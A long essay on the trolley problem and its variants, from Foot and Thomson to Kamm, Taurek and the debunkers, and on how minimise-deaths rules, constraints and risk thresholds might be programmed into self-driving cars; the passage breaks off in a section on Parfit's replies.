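# The trolley problem, machine decisions and the counting of lives in advance

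## The trolley cases and the contradiction they produce

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley is rolling towards five people, and the only way to save them will kill a sixth. Most people accept switching the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing, but most reject pushing a man off a bridge so that his body stops it. One person dies and five are saved in both cases, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what else could distinguish them. Lawyers, doctors, psychologists and engineers have also taken up the question.

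Some machines, especially self-driving cars, may face a forced choice, in which every option will probably kill someone. Their builders have to give them a pre-set rule, which settles before the danger arises whom the machine will save and whom it will put at risk. The obvious candidate is the minimise-deaths rule, which picks the option with the fewest expected deaths. This rule matches most people's answer in the side-track case but contradicts it in the bridge case, so anyone drawn to the rule needs to know whether the rule or the people are mistaken.

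### The cases

The runaway tram comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), though German criminal lawyers had argued over similar railway cases before her. Her driver cannot stop the tram and can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot thought he should clearly steer towards the one man. She was interested in comparing this with a second case, in which a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for some crime. Nobody knows who did it, but the judge could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, but most of us are appalled by it.

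She also compared two medical cases. Doctors with a scarce drug will give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose rather than to one patient who needs all of it. The same doctors would not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save as many people.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, turned the medical example into the one now called Transplant. A surgeon has five dying patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he declines. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

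Thomson also replaced the driver with a bystander because she wanted an agent who had not been driving the trolley. In Bystander at the Switch, usually shortened to Switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by sees that he can throw a lever to send the trolley onto the side track, where it will kill one workman. She felt that he may throw the lever. If she is right, the driver's permission to steer cannot depend on the fact that he would otherwise kill five people himself.

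In Footbridge, the last of the standard cases, a very heavy man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track, and a shove would drop him in front of the trolley and stop it. Hallvard Lillehammer, in his edited volume *The Trolley Problem*, traces the case to the 1976 article in which Thomson named the trolley problem. He notes that she used it to replace the judge and the surgeon, whose professional duties might be influencing people's answers, with a stranger. Again, everybody Thomson asked said that the stranger may not push the man.

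### Six propositions that cannot all be true

The trolley cases pose no puzzle for a consequentialist, who holds that the right act or rule is the one with the best overall results. Five survivors are better than one, so the bystander should turn the trolley, the stranger should push and (leaving aside the effect on public trust in hospitals) the surgeon should operate. Transplant is the usual argument against consequentialism. Those who reject consequentialism mostly believe in constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to a person even when crossing the limit would bring better results. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, stresses that a constraint takes priority over the greater good and is not just weighed against it, so people may pursue the greater good only within the constraint. But the trolley cases are awkward for believers in constraints too, because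 they have to say what the constraint on killing rules out if it does not rule out killing the workman on the side track.

The philosopher Peter Königs treats the problem as a paradox, a piece of reasoning in which every step looks right and the result is a contradiction. With Switch and Footbridge standing in for two larger families of cases, it goes like this:

1. Killing one to save five is permissible in Switch.
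2. Killing one to save five is wrong in Footbridge.
3. So the trade is permissible in one of the cases and wrong in the other (from 1 and 2).
4. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally, the trade is permissible in both or in neither.
6. So the trade is permissible in both cases or in neither (from 4 and 5).

Propositions 3 and 6 contradict each other, so we must reject at least one of the propositions. Proposition 5 only requires us to treat like cases alike, and hardly anyone wants to reject it. A consequentialist rejects proposition 2 and would push the man. Someone who thinks bystanders should not pull the lever rejects proposition 1. Most of the philosophical work attacks proposition 4 by trying to find a morally relevant difference between the cases.

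Any proposed difference between the cases has to match the way people sort them, and it has to be something worth caring about once it is stated explicitly. If people's verdicts turned out to follow the victims' hair colour, everyone would conclude that the verdicts were worthless, not that hair colour matters morally. Kamm, who trusts judgements about cases more than most philosophers do, also accepts the second requirement.

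### Looking for the difference

The oldest proposal is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral thought. It distinguishes what a person intends, either as a goal or as a means to it, from what the person merely foresees as a side effect. Under the doctrine, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that they may not intend. Foot illustrated its appeal with the tram driver, who would not go on to kill the man on the narrow track with a crowbar if he survived by clinging to the tunnel wall. The judge, however, needs his man dead and must arrange another way to kill him if the hanging fails. Similarly, the surgeon needs the young man's organs, and the plan on the bridge depends on the heavy man's body.

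Foot nevertheless rejected the doctrine, and her counterexample is hard to answer. Hospital staff can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, of no use to anyone, yet making the gas still seems wrong. It is also unclear how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as intended. Foot imagined a party of cavers who dynamite a fat man out of the mouth of a flooding cave, then say they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Defenders of the doctrine would reject this excuse, but they need a rule that explains why.

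Thomson's Loop case raises the opposite objection. The side track rejoins the main line, so the diverted trolley would come back and hit the five if the one workman were not heavy enough to stop it. The bystander now needs the workman to be there, just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson could not believe that a few extra yards of track make a major moral difference, and she concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley. Her immediate target was Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but the case is also a problem for double effect if the bystander counts as intending the collision. A defender of double effect can answer that he does not intend it, or that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about Loop than about Switch, so the case challenges the doctrine but does not refute it.

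Foot's own solution was to distinguish negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. Killing someone breaches a negative duty, while letting someone die breaches at most a positive one. The tram driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. Giving out the scarce drug is a choice between positive duties, and there too the larger group should be helped. But the judge and the surgeon could only help people by injuring someone, so nothing follows about them from the driver's case. The distinction also resolves the gas case, since making the gas would injure one patient in order to help others.

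Foot's distinction between killing and letting die does not deal with the bystander. If he leaves the lever alone, he kills nobody, and the five die because he failed to save them. Like the surgeon, he is choosing between killing one and letting five die, yet he seems free to pull the lever, so the distinction is too strict for bystanders. Kamm found that it is also too lax for drivers. Suppose the driver cannot steer but has a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge into the tram's path. He will kill somebody whatever he does, so on Foot's account he should press it and kill one instead of five. Kamm thinks he may not press it, and that he may not stop the tram with a bomb if a fragment will kill someone nearby.

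Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and because he does so without using means that would in themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning the trolley does not wrong the workman if it happens to miss him, whereas toppling a man off a bridge acts on him rather than on the threat, and wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Thomson tested the idea on hospital cases. If poisonous fumes from the building next door are drifting towards a ward of five, it seems permissible to deflect them into a room with one patient. If a ceiling is about to fall on the five and the only pump that can hold it up gives off fumes that will kill the one, it does not seem permissible to use the pump, because the rescuers would be creating a new threat.

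Set side by side, the cases show why a single distinction was never going to be enough.

| Case | If the agent does nothing | Does the rescue depend on the one person being hit or used? | Does the agent redirect an existing threat? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot's tram driver | He kills five | No | Yes | Permissible |
| Switch | He lets five die | No | Yes | Permissible |
| Loop | He lets five die | Yes | Yes | Disputed; permissible for Thomson |
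| Footbridge | He lets five die | Yes | Yes, by toppling a man into its path | Wrong |
| Hospital gas | The staff let five die | No | No | Wrong |
| Transplant | The surgeon lets five die | Yes | No | Wrong |

Redirecting a threat comes closest to matching the verdicts, but it does not fit Footbridge, which forced Thomson to add her condition about rights. She admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should make an exception only for diverting a burden that is already falling on people. One of Kamm's cases suggests that this exception is also too narrow. The five are sitting on a large turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new spot will start a rockslide that kills someone. The bystander creates a new danger instead of redirecting the trolley, yet swinging the turntable seems about as acceptable as throwing the lever.

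Kamm's own proposal, the principle of permissible harm, depends on the causal order of the good and the harm. A lesser harm is acceptable when it results from the five being safe, or from something that simply amounts to their being safe. The trolley's rolling away from the five and their being free of it are one event under two descriptions, rather than cause and effect. A death that the departing trolley causes therefore comes after the good, and the same goes for the rockslide. A harm is unacceptable when it comes directly from a mere tool of rescue, such as the bomb, or when it is itself the tool, as on the bridge. Loop is acceptable because the turn has already freed the five from the original danger, and the workman's body only blocks a further danger that the turn created. Kamm thinks the principle reflects how people stand to one another. In the acceptable cases one person takes the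 place of others as the victim, whereas in the unacceptable ones he is treated as beneath them.

Kamm herself supplies the most damaging counterexample. A tractor is also heading toward the five people threatened by the trolley. Turning the trolley will kill one person, but on its way the trolley will trip a harmless switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems fine, yet the principle wrongly condemns the act because the five are not yet safe from the tractor when the trolley turns away. Kamm presents the principle as rough and in need of repair, but the repairs raise a deeper worry. A rule elaborate enough to get trolleys, tractors and turntables right begins to look more like a description of people's reactions than a reason anyone could give to the man on the side track.

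### Thomson changes her mind

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson gave up proposition 1 and concluded that the bystander may not pull the lever. Kamm reports the argument in detail before attacking it. Thomson imagined that the bystander could also send the trolley down a third track, where he himself is standing. She argued that it would be indecent to sacrifice the workman when the bystander could save the five by sacrificing himself. Morality doesn't require him to give up his life, but if he is unwilling to die, he must let the five die. The same holds without the third track, because he would still be forcing on a stranger a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself, and the workman has not agreed to it. The driver's position is different, because if he fails to steer he kills five people unjustly. Thomson thus returned to Foot's solution forty-one years after Foot proposed it,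 and dropped the case she had used to refute it.

Kamm replies that imposing a loss on someone differs from demanding that he volunteer for it. A man with one spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people rather than to a sixth, though he could rightly keep it if he needed it himself. Someone may put up a barrier in front of the five knowing that the trolley will glance off it and kill another person, even if he would have hesitated had he been the one in the way. Thomson could set aside the first example as a case of letting die, but the barrier is harder for her to answer.

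Even if Thomson was right to change her view about bystanders, the puzzle remains. She relied on the principle that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead, and that principle would also require the tram driver to press the button that topples the man off the bridge. Anyone who thinks the driver should steer but should not press the button still has to explain why some ways of killing one to avoid killing five are acceptable and others are not.

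### The pessimistic answer

After half a century of searching for a principle that explains these verdicts, some have concluded that there is none. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene varied the bridge case so that the heavy man falls through a trapdoor when someone throws a switch, and most people then accepted the trade. The man's body is still used to stop the trolley, so the missing element seems to be the shove, which is a poor basis for a moral principle. According to Lillehammer, Greene's wider view is that the trolley experiments have exposed patterns in moral thinking that do not survive scrutiny. Greene would dismiss the intuition against pushing. Königs goes further and distrusts the verdicts in both cases, so propositions 1 and 2 lose their support and the contradiction disappears. He argues that we can be fairly confident the features people react to are arbitrary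 without knowing what those features are. Dilemmas about self-driving cars are similar enough to trolley cases that he would distrust gut reactions to them too, and reason instead from more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that drivers should not shift their risks onto pedestrians.

There are decent replies. Kamm gave her driver a button to exclude the idea that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong, and she still finds pressing it wrong. Hers is one philosopher's verdict against Greene's majority, but the case for a constraint on killing never depended on the bridge alone. In Foot's hospital, making the gas still looks wrong even though nobody touches the sixth patient or wishes him harm, so squeamishness about shoving cannot be the explanation there. The failure to find one principle that covers every case may also mean only that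 several principles apply. Lillehammer reports that Fiona Woollard draws this lesson and holds that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it is sound, but that the trolley cases show others are needed too.

Another reply is that general judgements may only summarise reactions to cases, so anyone who distrusts those reactions should distrust the judgements too. Königs answers that reactions to runaway trolleys can only be a tiny part of what formed these judgements, which seems right. But general judgements do not settle Transplant by themselves. "Fewer deaths are better" favours operating, "a person's body is his own" counts against it, and most people became sure which should win by considering the case itself. The pessimists have a strong argument against relying on the difference between a case with a loop of track and one with a tractor, but a much weaker argument against the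 verdict on the surgeon.

### From the lever to the rule

All these cases concern what somebody may do now, with the trolley already moving. Thomson emphasized this with the case of a surgeon who poisoned his five patients himself, hoping to inherit from them, and has since repented. If he does not operate, he will have murdered five people, and if he does, he will have killed one. Thomson argued that he still may not cut up the young man, because what matters is the choice he has now, which is between killing one person and failing to save five.

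Whoever writes a rule for a machine decides before anything is moving and before anyone is on the side track. The outcomes are probabilities, whereas the classic cases stipulate certain death, which Foot pointed out at the start was artificial. One rule will also govern many crashes, and several people and institutions will contribute to it. Even the distinction between driver and bystander becomes less clear, since an engineer who decides in March how a car will swerve in November is neither driving the car nor passing by when it swerves.

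One trolley case involves a promise made beforehand. A mayor puts picnic tables on a dead-end track unused for ten years, invites patients from the city hospital to eat there and guarantees that no trolley will ever come down it. One day a trolley runs away towards five workmen on the main line while a patient is having lunch on the dead-end track, and the mayor happens to be standing by the switch. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley, because the patient had relied on an official promise, and was surprised that some people disagreed. William FitzPatrick, in an essay that Lillehammer summarises, bases even an ordinary bystander's permission to turn the trolley on reasonable norms, settled in advance, for sharing the risk of death in public places. If either of them is right, what the bystander may do depends partly on what people could fairly have settled beforehand.

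## What a machine that minimises deaths would do

The minimise-deaths rule is short enough to write as a program. For each option, the machine estimates every affected person's probability of dying if it takes that option, and adds the probabilities together. It then takes the option with the lowest total. If pᵢ(a) stands for person i's probability of dying under option a, the number to minimise is

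D(a) = p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₙ(a)

which is the expected number of deaths. The sum is correct even when people's fates are linked, as they are for passengers in the same car.

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld describe the general method in *Digital Humanism* (2022). A programmer gives every possible outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities and has the system pick the option with the highest expected value. An engineer can adjust only the values and the probabilities. The minimise-deaths rule fixes the values by counting each death as minus one and everything else as zero.

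| Case | Expected deaths if the machine does nothing | Expected deaths if it intervenes | What the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 5 | 1 | Throw the lever |
| Footbridge | 5 | 1 | Push the man |
| Transplant | 5 | 1 | Operate |

The three rows have the same numbers because the program's only inputs are probabilities of death. Better sensors would not help, because the program has no input for whether a side track or a man's body saves the five.

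Using realistic odds does not help much either. A man pushed in front of a trolley might well fail to stop it, but if he stops it with probability q, pushing him gives 1 + 5(1 − q) expected deaths, which is below 5 whenever q is above 0.2. The same formula applies to a surgeon whose transplants each succeed with probability q. Minimising expected deaths can also concentrate the danger on one person. If five pedestrians each face a 20% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 1.0, so a car following the rule would swerve into a sixth pedestrian whose risk would be 90%.

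Minimising deaths can mean letting one person die to save others. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention a badly injured young motorcyclist whose healthy organs could save several other patients. Doctors must do everything they can for him, but the rule would require them to withhold treatment. A ban on killing would not obviously protect him, because the doctors would only be letting him die.

### The rescue in *I, Robot*

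Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also use a scene from the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which two cars are sinking in a river, one with a man called Spooner inside and the other with a girl called Sarah. A robot rips open Spooner's door and drags him out while he shouts at it to save her instead, and she dies. Spooner later explains that the robot had put his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. He thinks 11% was "more than enough" and that a human would have known it.

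A machine that minimises expected deaths would make the same choice as the robot. Rescuing Spooner leaves 0.55 + 1 = 1.55 expected deaths, while going to Sarah leaves 1 + 0.89 = 1.89. If her car held four children, each with an 11% chance of being saved, going to them would give 0.44 expected survivors, just short of Spooner's 0.45. With five children it would give 0.55, so the machine would leave Spooner and go to them. If the five children's chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is about 44%, slightly below Spooner's 45%, so a machine designed to maximise the chance that somebody survives would still rescue him. Minimising expected deaths favours the children because it also counts the small chances of saving two or more of them.

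Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object to all such arithmetic because they hold that one life cannot be compared with another. Spooner's complaint is poor support for that view, since he seems to compare the two lives himself and put the child's first, and they would forbid programmers to weigh victims by age. His better complaint is that he was willing to give up his own chance and asked the robot to save her, but the program has no way to take that into account.

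### When the decision is made

A human rescuer at that river would have to choose on the spot. According to Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, a self-driving car decides nothing in the moments before a crash, because people made the decision when they chose its programming. That can be a long process involving legislators, the manufacturer and individual programmers.

This seems right about the rule but slightly too strong about the crash. The programmers do not know who will be standing where. The car estimates the probabilities from its sensors, and a slightly different estimate may send it left instead of right. People decide in advance how circumstances will determine who dies, so they are answerable for the pattern of deaths even if they could not have foreseen any particular death.

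When a system learns from examples, perhaps nobody writes a rule for forced choices. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think this makes no difference, since people still select the training examples, decide on the correct answers and judge when the system has learned enough. But crashes with several possible victims are rare, and the examples may not include any. The car would then extrapolate from ordinary driving, and nobody would have chosen how it behaves in such a crash. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard reports a related point from the philosophers Basl and Behrends, that teaching a system to behave well in trolley-like cases uses up resources and may make the car worse at something else.

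Developers who face that trade-off are still deciding in advance, but through training priorities. They can also run a trained system through simulated crashes. If they find that it swerves into lone pedestrians and they release it anyway, they have adopted a pre-set rule just as if they had written it into the code. They also adopt a rule if they release the system without running the simulations, though they don't know what it is.

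### Forbidding the machine to kill

A constraint could make the machine spare the man on the bridge. The machine would first discard every option that breaks the constraint, then minimise deaths among the rest. A ban on killing rules out the push and the operation, but it also rules out the lever, because a bystander who throws it kills the workman. The machine would then let five people die in the lever case, the only one of the three where most people want it to act.

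Perhaps the machine should give killing a heavy weight instead of ruling it out entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that if a theory allows someone to kill one innocent person only to save a thousand or more, it is natural to model killing as a thousand times worse than letting die. More generally, if a death the machine causes counts as much as k deaths it fails to prevent, the machine throws the lever in Switch only if k is below 5, and refuses to push in Footbridge only if k is above 5. No single value of k gives both answers, since each case involves one death caused and five prevented.

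An absolute ban on killing has a different problem with Foot's tram driver, or a car whose brakes have failed. Both will kill somebody whichever way they steer, so the ban rules out every option. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a paper that applies Kant's philosophy of law to self-driving cars, follows Foot in treating this as a conflict between duties not to kill.

The conflict is also a technical problem for programmers. In standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, nobody can have a duty both to do something and not to do it. A program that derives such a contradiction can then derive anything. Yet real laws sometimes conflict by accident. A town might require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop outside military bases, and an agency might then put up a stop sign outside a base. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* recommends logics that can represent such a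 conflict and revise the rules to remove it.

Under this proposal, a public authority must decide between killing one person and killing five, and it may choose either so long as it follows due process. But this leaves the authority with the same question the engineers had. A law that sent every car towards the larger group would also be consistent, and most people would want a reason for rejecting it.

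### Forbidding the machine to use people

A ban on using people comes closer to the usual verdicts. An engineer could test each plan by removing the victim from the scenario and checking whether the plan still works. Pulling the lever would still save the five if the workman weren't there, but the push and the operation would save no one without their victims, so the ban permits Switch and forbids the other two.

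The test also requires a far more capable machine, because the program now needs a model of what causes what, whereas the original needed only a list of probabilities. The earlier counterexamples still apply, since the test permits making the gas in Foot's hospital case and forbids turning the trolley in Thomson's Loop.

Intentions are even harder to program than causes. A machine that compares totals does not obviously intend anything about the people it hits. Any intention behind the collision presumably belongs to the people who wrote the software, who were thinking about thousands of possible crashes at once. They don't want any particular pedestrian dead or need his body for anything, but the doctrine of double effect was meant to assess an agent with a specific plan for specific people.

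### Does a car that stays on course kill anyone?

The ban could instead forbid the machine from doing harm but let it allow harm. Engineers would then need to know whether a car that continues on its course is doing harm or allowing it.

Woollard illustrates the distinction with Bob, who has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one version a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear the way in time only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but would then reach the hospital too late. It seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder but permissible for him to refuse to block it. Woollard's explanation rests on what it takes for people's bodies and belongings to be their own. Victor's body is not really his if others may crush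 it whenever they need to, nor is Bob's if he must put it at the service of whoever needs it more.

It is unclear how either protection applies to a car. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose view Woollard discusses, argue that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to human agents because they lack consciousness, and so have no beliefs or desires and do not act for reasons. An earthquake violates nobody's rights, and only its consequences can be good or bad. If cars are like earthquakes, it would be best for them to behave like consequentialists. But Talbot and his colleagues find it hard to see why designing a machine that will kill someone is less wrong than killing her yourself. Christian List argues instead that a car can have beliefs and desires in the sense that a corporation can, and that designers could even make it a morally responsible agent.

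Woollard thinks conventions may have to settle the question. People already treat drivers as doing what their cars do. A driver who is too frightened to swerve as his car skids into a pedestrian has done harm, even though he didn't move and didn't intend it. So she rejects the philosopher Warren Quinn's proposal that people do harm through an object when they control it and intend its harmful action. Someone who lets a log roll into his enemy, when he could have stopped it with a stone, meets both conditions but only allows the harm. Whether a driver does harm through his car seems to depend on how closely people identify him with it, and nobody has quite that relation to a driverless car.

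However, Woollard insists that some constraint must apply to driverless cars. Suppose a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. Clearly it should stop, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would count as doing harm. The minimise-deaths rule gives a tie. With two dying passengers on board, the rule would require the car to drive over the pedestrian, which makes this case about as strong a counterexample as the surgeon.

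If driving on counts as killing, a car that is heading for five people and could swerve into one is in the position of Foot's tram driver, not the bystander. It will kill somebody either way, so a constraint against killing gives no reason to hit the five rather than the one. A designer could have the car take whichever of its possible paths would kill the fewest people, while forbidding it to run anybody over to save people it does not itself endanger.

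Geoff Keeling's motorcycle case, which Woollard also examines, tests that second part. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. The car could instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but deflect the skid. Keeling thought it too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that if the car is empty, it is hard to say who would bear the demand, since the car has no life to protect and its programmers must write some response anyway. She thinks regulators could require cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using the roads, provided that people agreed intervening was permissible, the law protected those responsible and the engineering was feasible.

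But Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, which defenders of a constraint would dispute. Passengers also change the case, because a car that puts itself in the way of a crash carries them into danger. They need protection against being harmed, whereas a human driver would need permission not to sacrifice himself. Woollard suggests that people may be negotiating new moral distinctions for machines rather than finding out how the old ones apply.

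### A limit on risk

A car can't predict with certainty what its options will do, so a ban on killing needs a rule for how likely a death must be before the ban applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers for absolute bans. The first applies the ban to any risk of death, which would forbid almost every act, including driving a friend to the airport. The second applies it only when death is certain, which is hardly ever the case. The third sets a threshold, so that an option is forbidden when its probability of killing an innocent person is above, say, 5%.

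A problem with thresholds is that they can permit each of two manoeuvres separately but forbid doing both. Suppose each manoeuvre carries a 4% risk of killing somebody, which is within the limit. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them kills somebody is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is over the limit.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, based an objection to absolute constraints on this problem. Two skiers are coming down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes he should kill a deliberate murderer to protect the ten, but must never kill an innocent person who is unaware of the danger. He cannot tell which kind the skiers are. If each has an independent probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p². That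 can exceed the threshold for forbidding a shot when p does not, so he may shoot each skier but not both. If he could hit both with one bullet, that shot would be forbidden even though two separate shots would each be allowed.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither skier's risk of being wrongly killed exceeds the limit. Such a limit would be easy to program, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The original problem returns when several small risks fall on the same person. The limit would also favour endangering many people slightly over endangering one person a little more. A 5% limit would allow a car to expose a hundred people to a 4% risk of death each, with four expected deaths, to avoid exposing one person to a 6% risk.

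Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, proposes judging each choice only on its own. He thinks a marksman who shoots both skiers with one bullet is still making two choices, just as someone might press a single button that sends a lie to a friend and also steals money for charity. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has one choice, and its risk is over the limit. Whether he may fire the same bullet at the same two people then depends on whether he could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

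Tarsney argues that absolutists have to accept something of the kind, using a chain of cases. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it in separate emergencies, although it is about 99.996% certain that at least one innocent person will die. One agent may then presumably take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, then all at once, then by pressing one master button, and then as a single choice. From there it seems a small step to permit killing exactly ten innocent people to save ten thousand, and then to permit it when the agent knows their names. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the step from a thousand separate choices to a single one.

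Whoever sets a rule for a whole fleet of cars makes a single decision that creates a small risk of killing in each of a great many situations. With enough cars on the road, some of those risks will almost certainly end in death. If the constraint applies to the combined risk of a single choice, it may forbid every pre-set rule, including a rule to brake in a straight line. Huemer makes a parallel point about criminal courts. Any system that convicts a reasonable number of people will convict some innocent ones, so an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent may rule out criminal justice.

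One possible solution is to ban only intentional killing, since people may know their own intentions even when they cannot predict the outcome. Huemer objects that they may still not know whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. His objection matters less on the road, where hardly anyone is trying to kill. But a ban limited to intentional killing would also permit the hospital gas.

It is also hard to justify a particular threshold, because 5% seems no better founded than 4% or 6%. Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle of rational choice, which rejects an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this forbids an act once the probability that it breaks an absolute constraint reaches 50%. A judge could then pass a sentence with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney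 concedes that this looks too lax for serious constraints and leaves room for stricter principles.

The remaining approach drops the threshold and gives killing a fixed negative value, but caps the value of saving lives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of people is worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. A machine using these values would never take an action certain to kill an innocent person, however many people it could save, but it could accept a risk of up to 10% if enough lives were at stake. However, the cap makes each additional life worth less than the one before, and it is hard to see why saving one person should matter less because others are already safe.

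### Careless pedestrians and well-protected targets

The minimise-deaths rule also ignores how people came to be in danger. In an example from Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, six people walk into the road without paying attention, and a car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its own occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. If every injury would be fatal, a car following the rule would save the six by killing someone who was being careful. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think it unfair for that person to die because of other people's carelessness. They grant that accidents often hurt blameless people, but here someone would have programmed the car to sacrifice this one.

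The obvious fix is to count careless people for less, but it is hard to say how much less. If each of the six counted for less than a sixth of a careful person, the car would kill all six to save one careful person, even if the six had been inattentive only for a moment. Some of them might be children, or might have been following the person in front, and the car could hardly find this out in time. People also disagree about who created the danger. Woollard reports Antti Kauppinen's argument that the users of driverless cars are responsible for creating risks, so the cars should shift danger from innocent outsiders to their users. This protects the pedestrian on the pavement, but it does not settle whether the occupant should die to save six people who were careless themselves.

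Liability law could determine whom a self-driving car kills. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* describes five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a car that can save them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay for deaths regardless of fault, and one death costs less than five, so it will program the car to swerve. In American states that bar compensation for victims whose own negligence contributed to the accident, the five deaths would cost the manufacturer nothing, so it will program the car to drive on. The paper treats both outcomes as legitimate where the respective rules apply, but the legislators who wrote those rules were probably not considering whom a car should kill.

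The rule can also turn safety equipment into a disadvantage. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and the one wearing a helmet would have a 40% chance of dying while the other would have a 60% chance. Under the rule, the car would hit the rider with the helmet. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make this objection about vehicles, arguing that if cars that could not avoid a crash aimed for the best-protected vehicle, people would have a reason to buy less protected ones.

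Someone who wants to minimise deaths can accept the point about incentives. The program adds up the deaths in one crash and treats everybody's equipment as fixed. Over many crashes people may respond to the rule, so a designer who wants the fewest deaths overall might instruct cars to ignore helmets and armour. The effect is probably small, because forced choices are rare and few riders would leave their helmets at home on account of them. But even if nobody changed their behaviour, the helmeted rider could still object. The car would hit him because he had protected himself, and he could reasonably think that unfair whatever the total number of deaths.

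## Whether the greater number should be saved

The most serious objections to the minimise-deaths rule concern killing or endangering one person to save others, which a pure rescue does not require. Suppose a lifeboat can reach five people stranded on one rock or one person on another, and the tide will cover both rocks before the boat can make a second trip. Foot thought doctors should give a scarce drug to the five patients who each need a fifth of it, and most people would send the lifeboat to the five for the same reason. If they are wrong, the rule fails even where it seems least open to objection. The tram driver's case would also be unsettled again, since the only reason to steer towards the one man is that fewer people would die.

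### Taurek's argument

The philosopher John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that nobody has a duty to save the five. In his version of Foot's example, the one patient who needs the whole dose is a man called David. His main argument goes like this:

1. A death is bad because of what the person who dies loses.
2. David would lose as much as any one of the five would.
3. Nobody would suffer all five losses, so their sum is not a loss to anyone.
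4. So if the five die, that is no worse an outcome than if David dies (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Unless the rescuer has a special duty to somebody, such as a contract, he must save one side rather than the other only if the alternative is a worse outcome.
6. So the rescuer does not have to save the five (from 4 and 5).

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Taurek pointed out that when many people each have a slight headache, nobody has a migraine. He thought it would be contemptible for a crowd of people to ask one person to accept great pain because their combined pain was greater. He suspected that people who count lives think of human beings the way they think of valuable objects, of which five are better than one.

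Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of being saved, even with fifty people on one side. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, and Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, describe this as a view about what rescuers should do. But Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, points out that Taurek wrote only that he himself would toss the coin. On Doggett's reading, a rescuer may choose in other ways, provided he does not pick the richest or the cleverest. Taurek told Kamm that he had started thinking about numbers because of a conflict among his own children. A parent who settles such a conflict with a counting rhyme does nothing wrong.

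Elizabeth Anscombe defended a similar permission ten years earlier in "Who Is Wronged?", a short reply to Foot. She asked which of the five could complain if the doctor gave the whole dose to the one. Any of them could object if the doctor wasted the drug, but he used it to save a life, and none of them had a special right to it. If none of the five can complain, it is hard to see whom the doctor has wronged.

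### Parfit's replies

Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves and their friends. If David owned the drug, he would be allowed to use it to save himself. A rescuer who knew and liked David would also be allowed to save him. Taurek thought a real duty to save five lives would not be so easily overridden, and concluded that there is no such duty.

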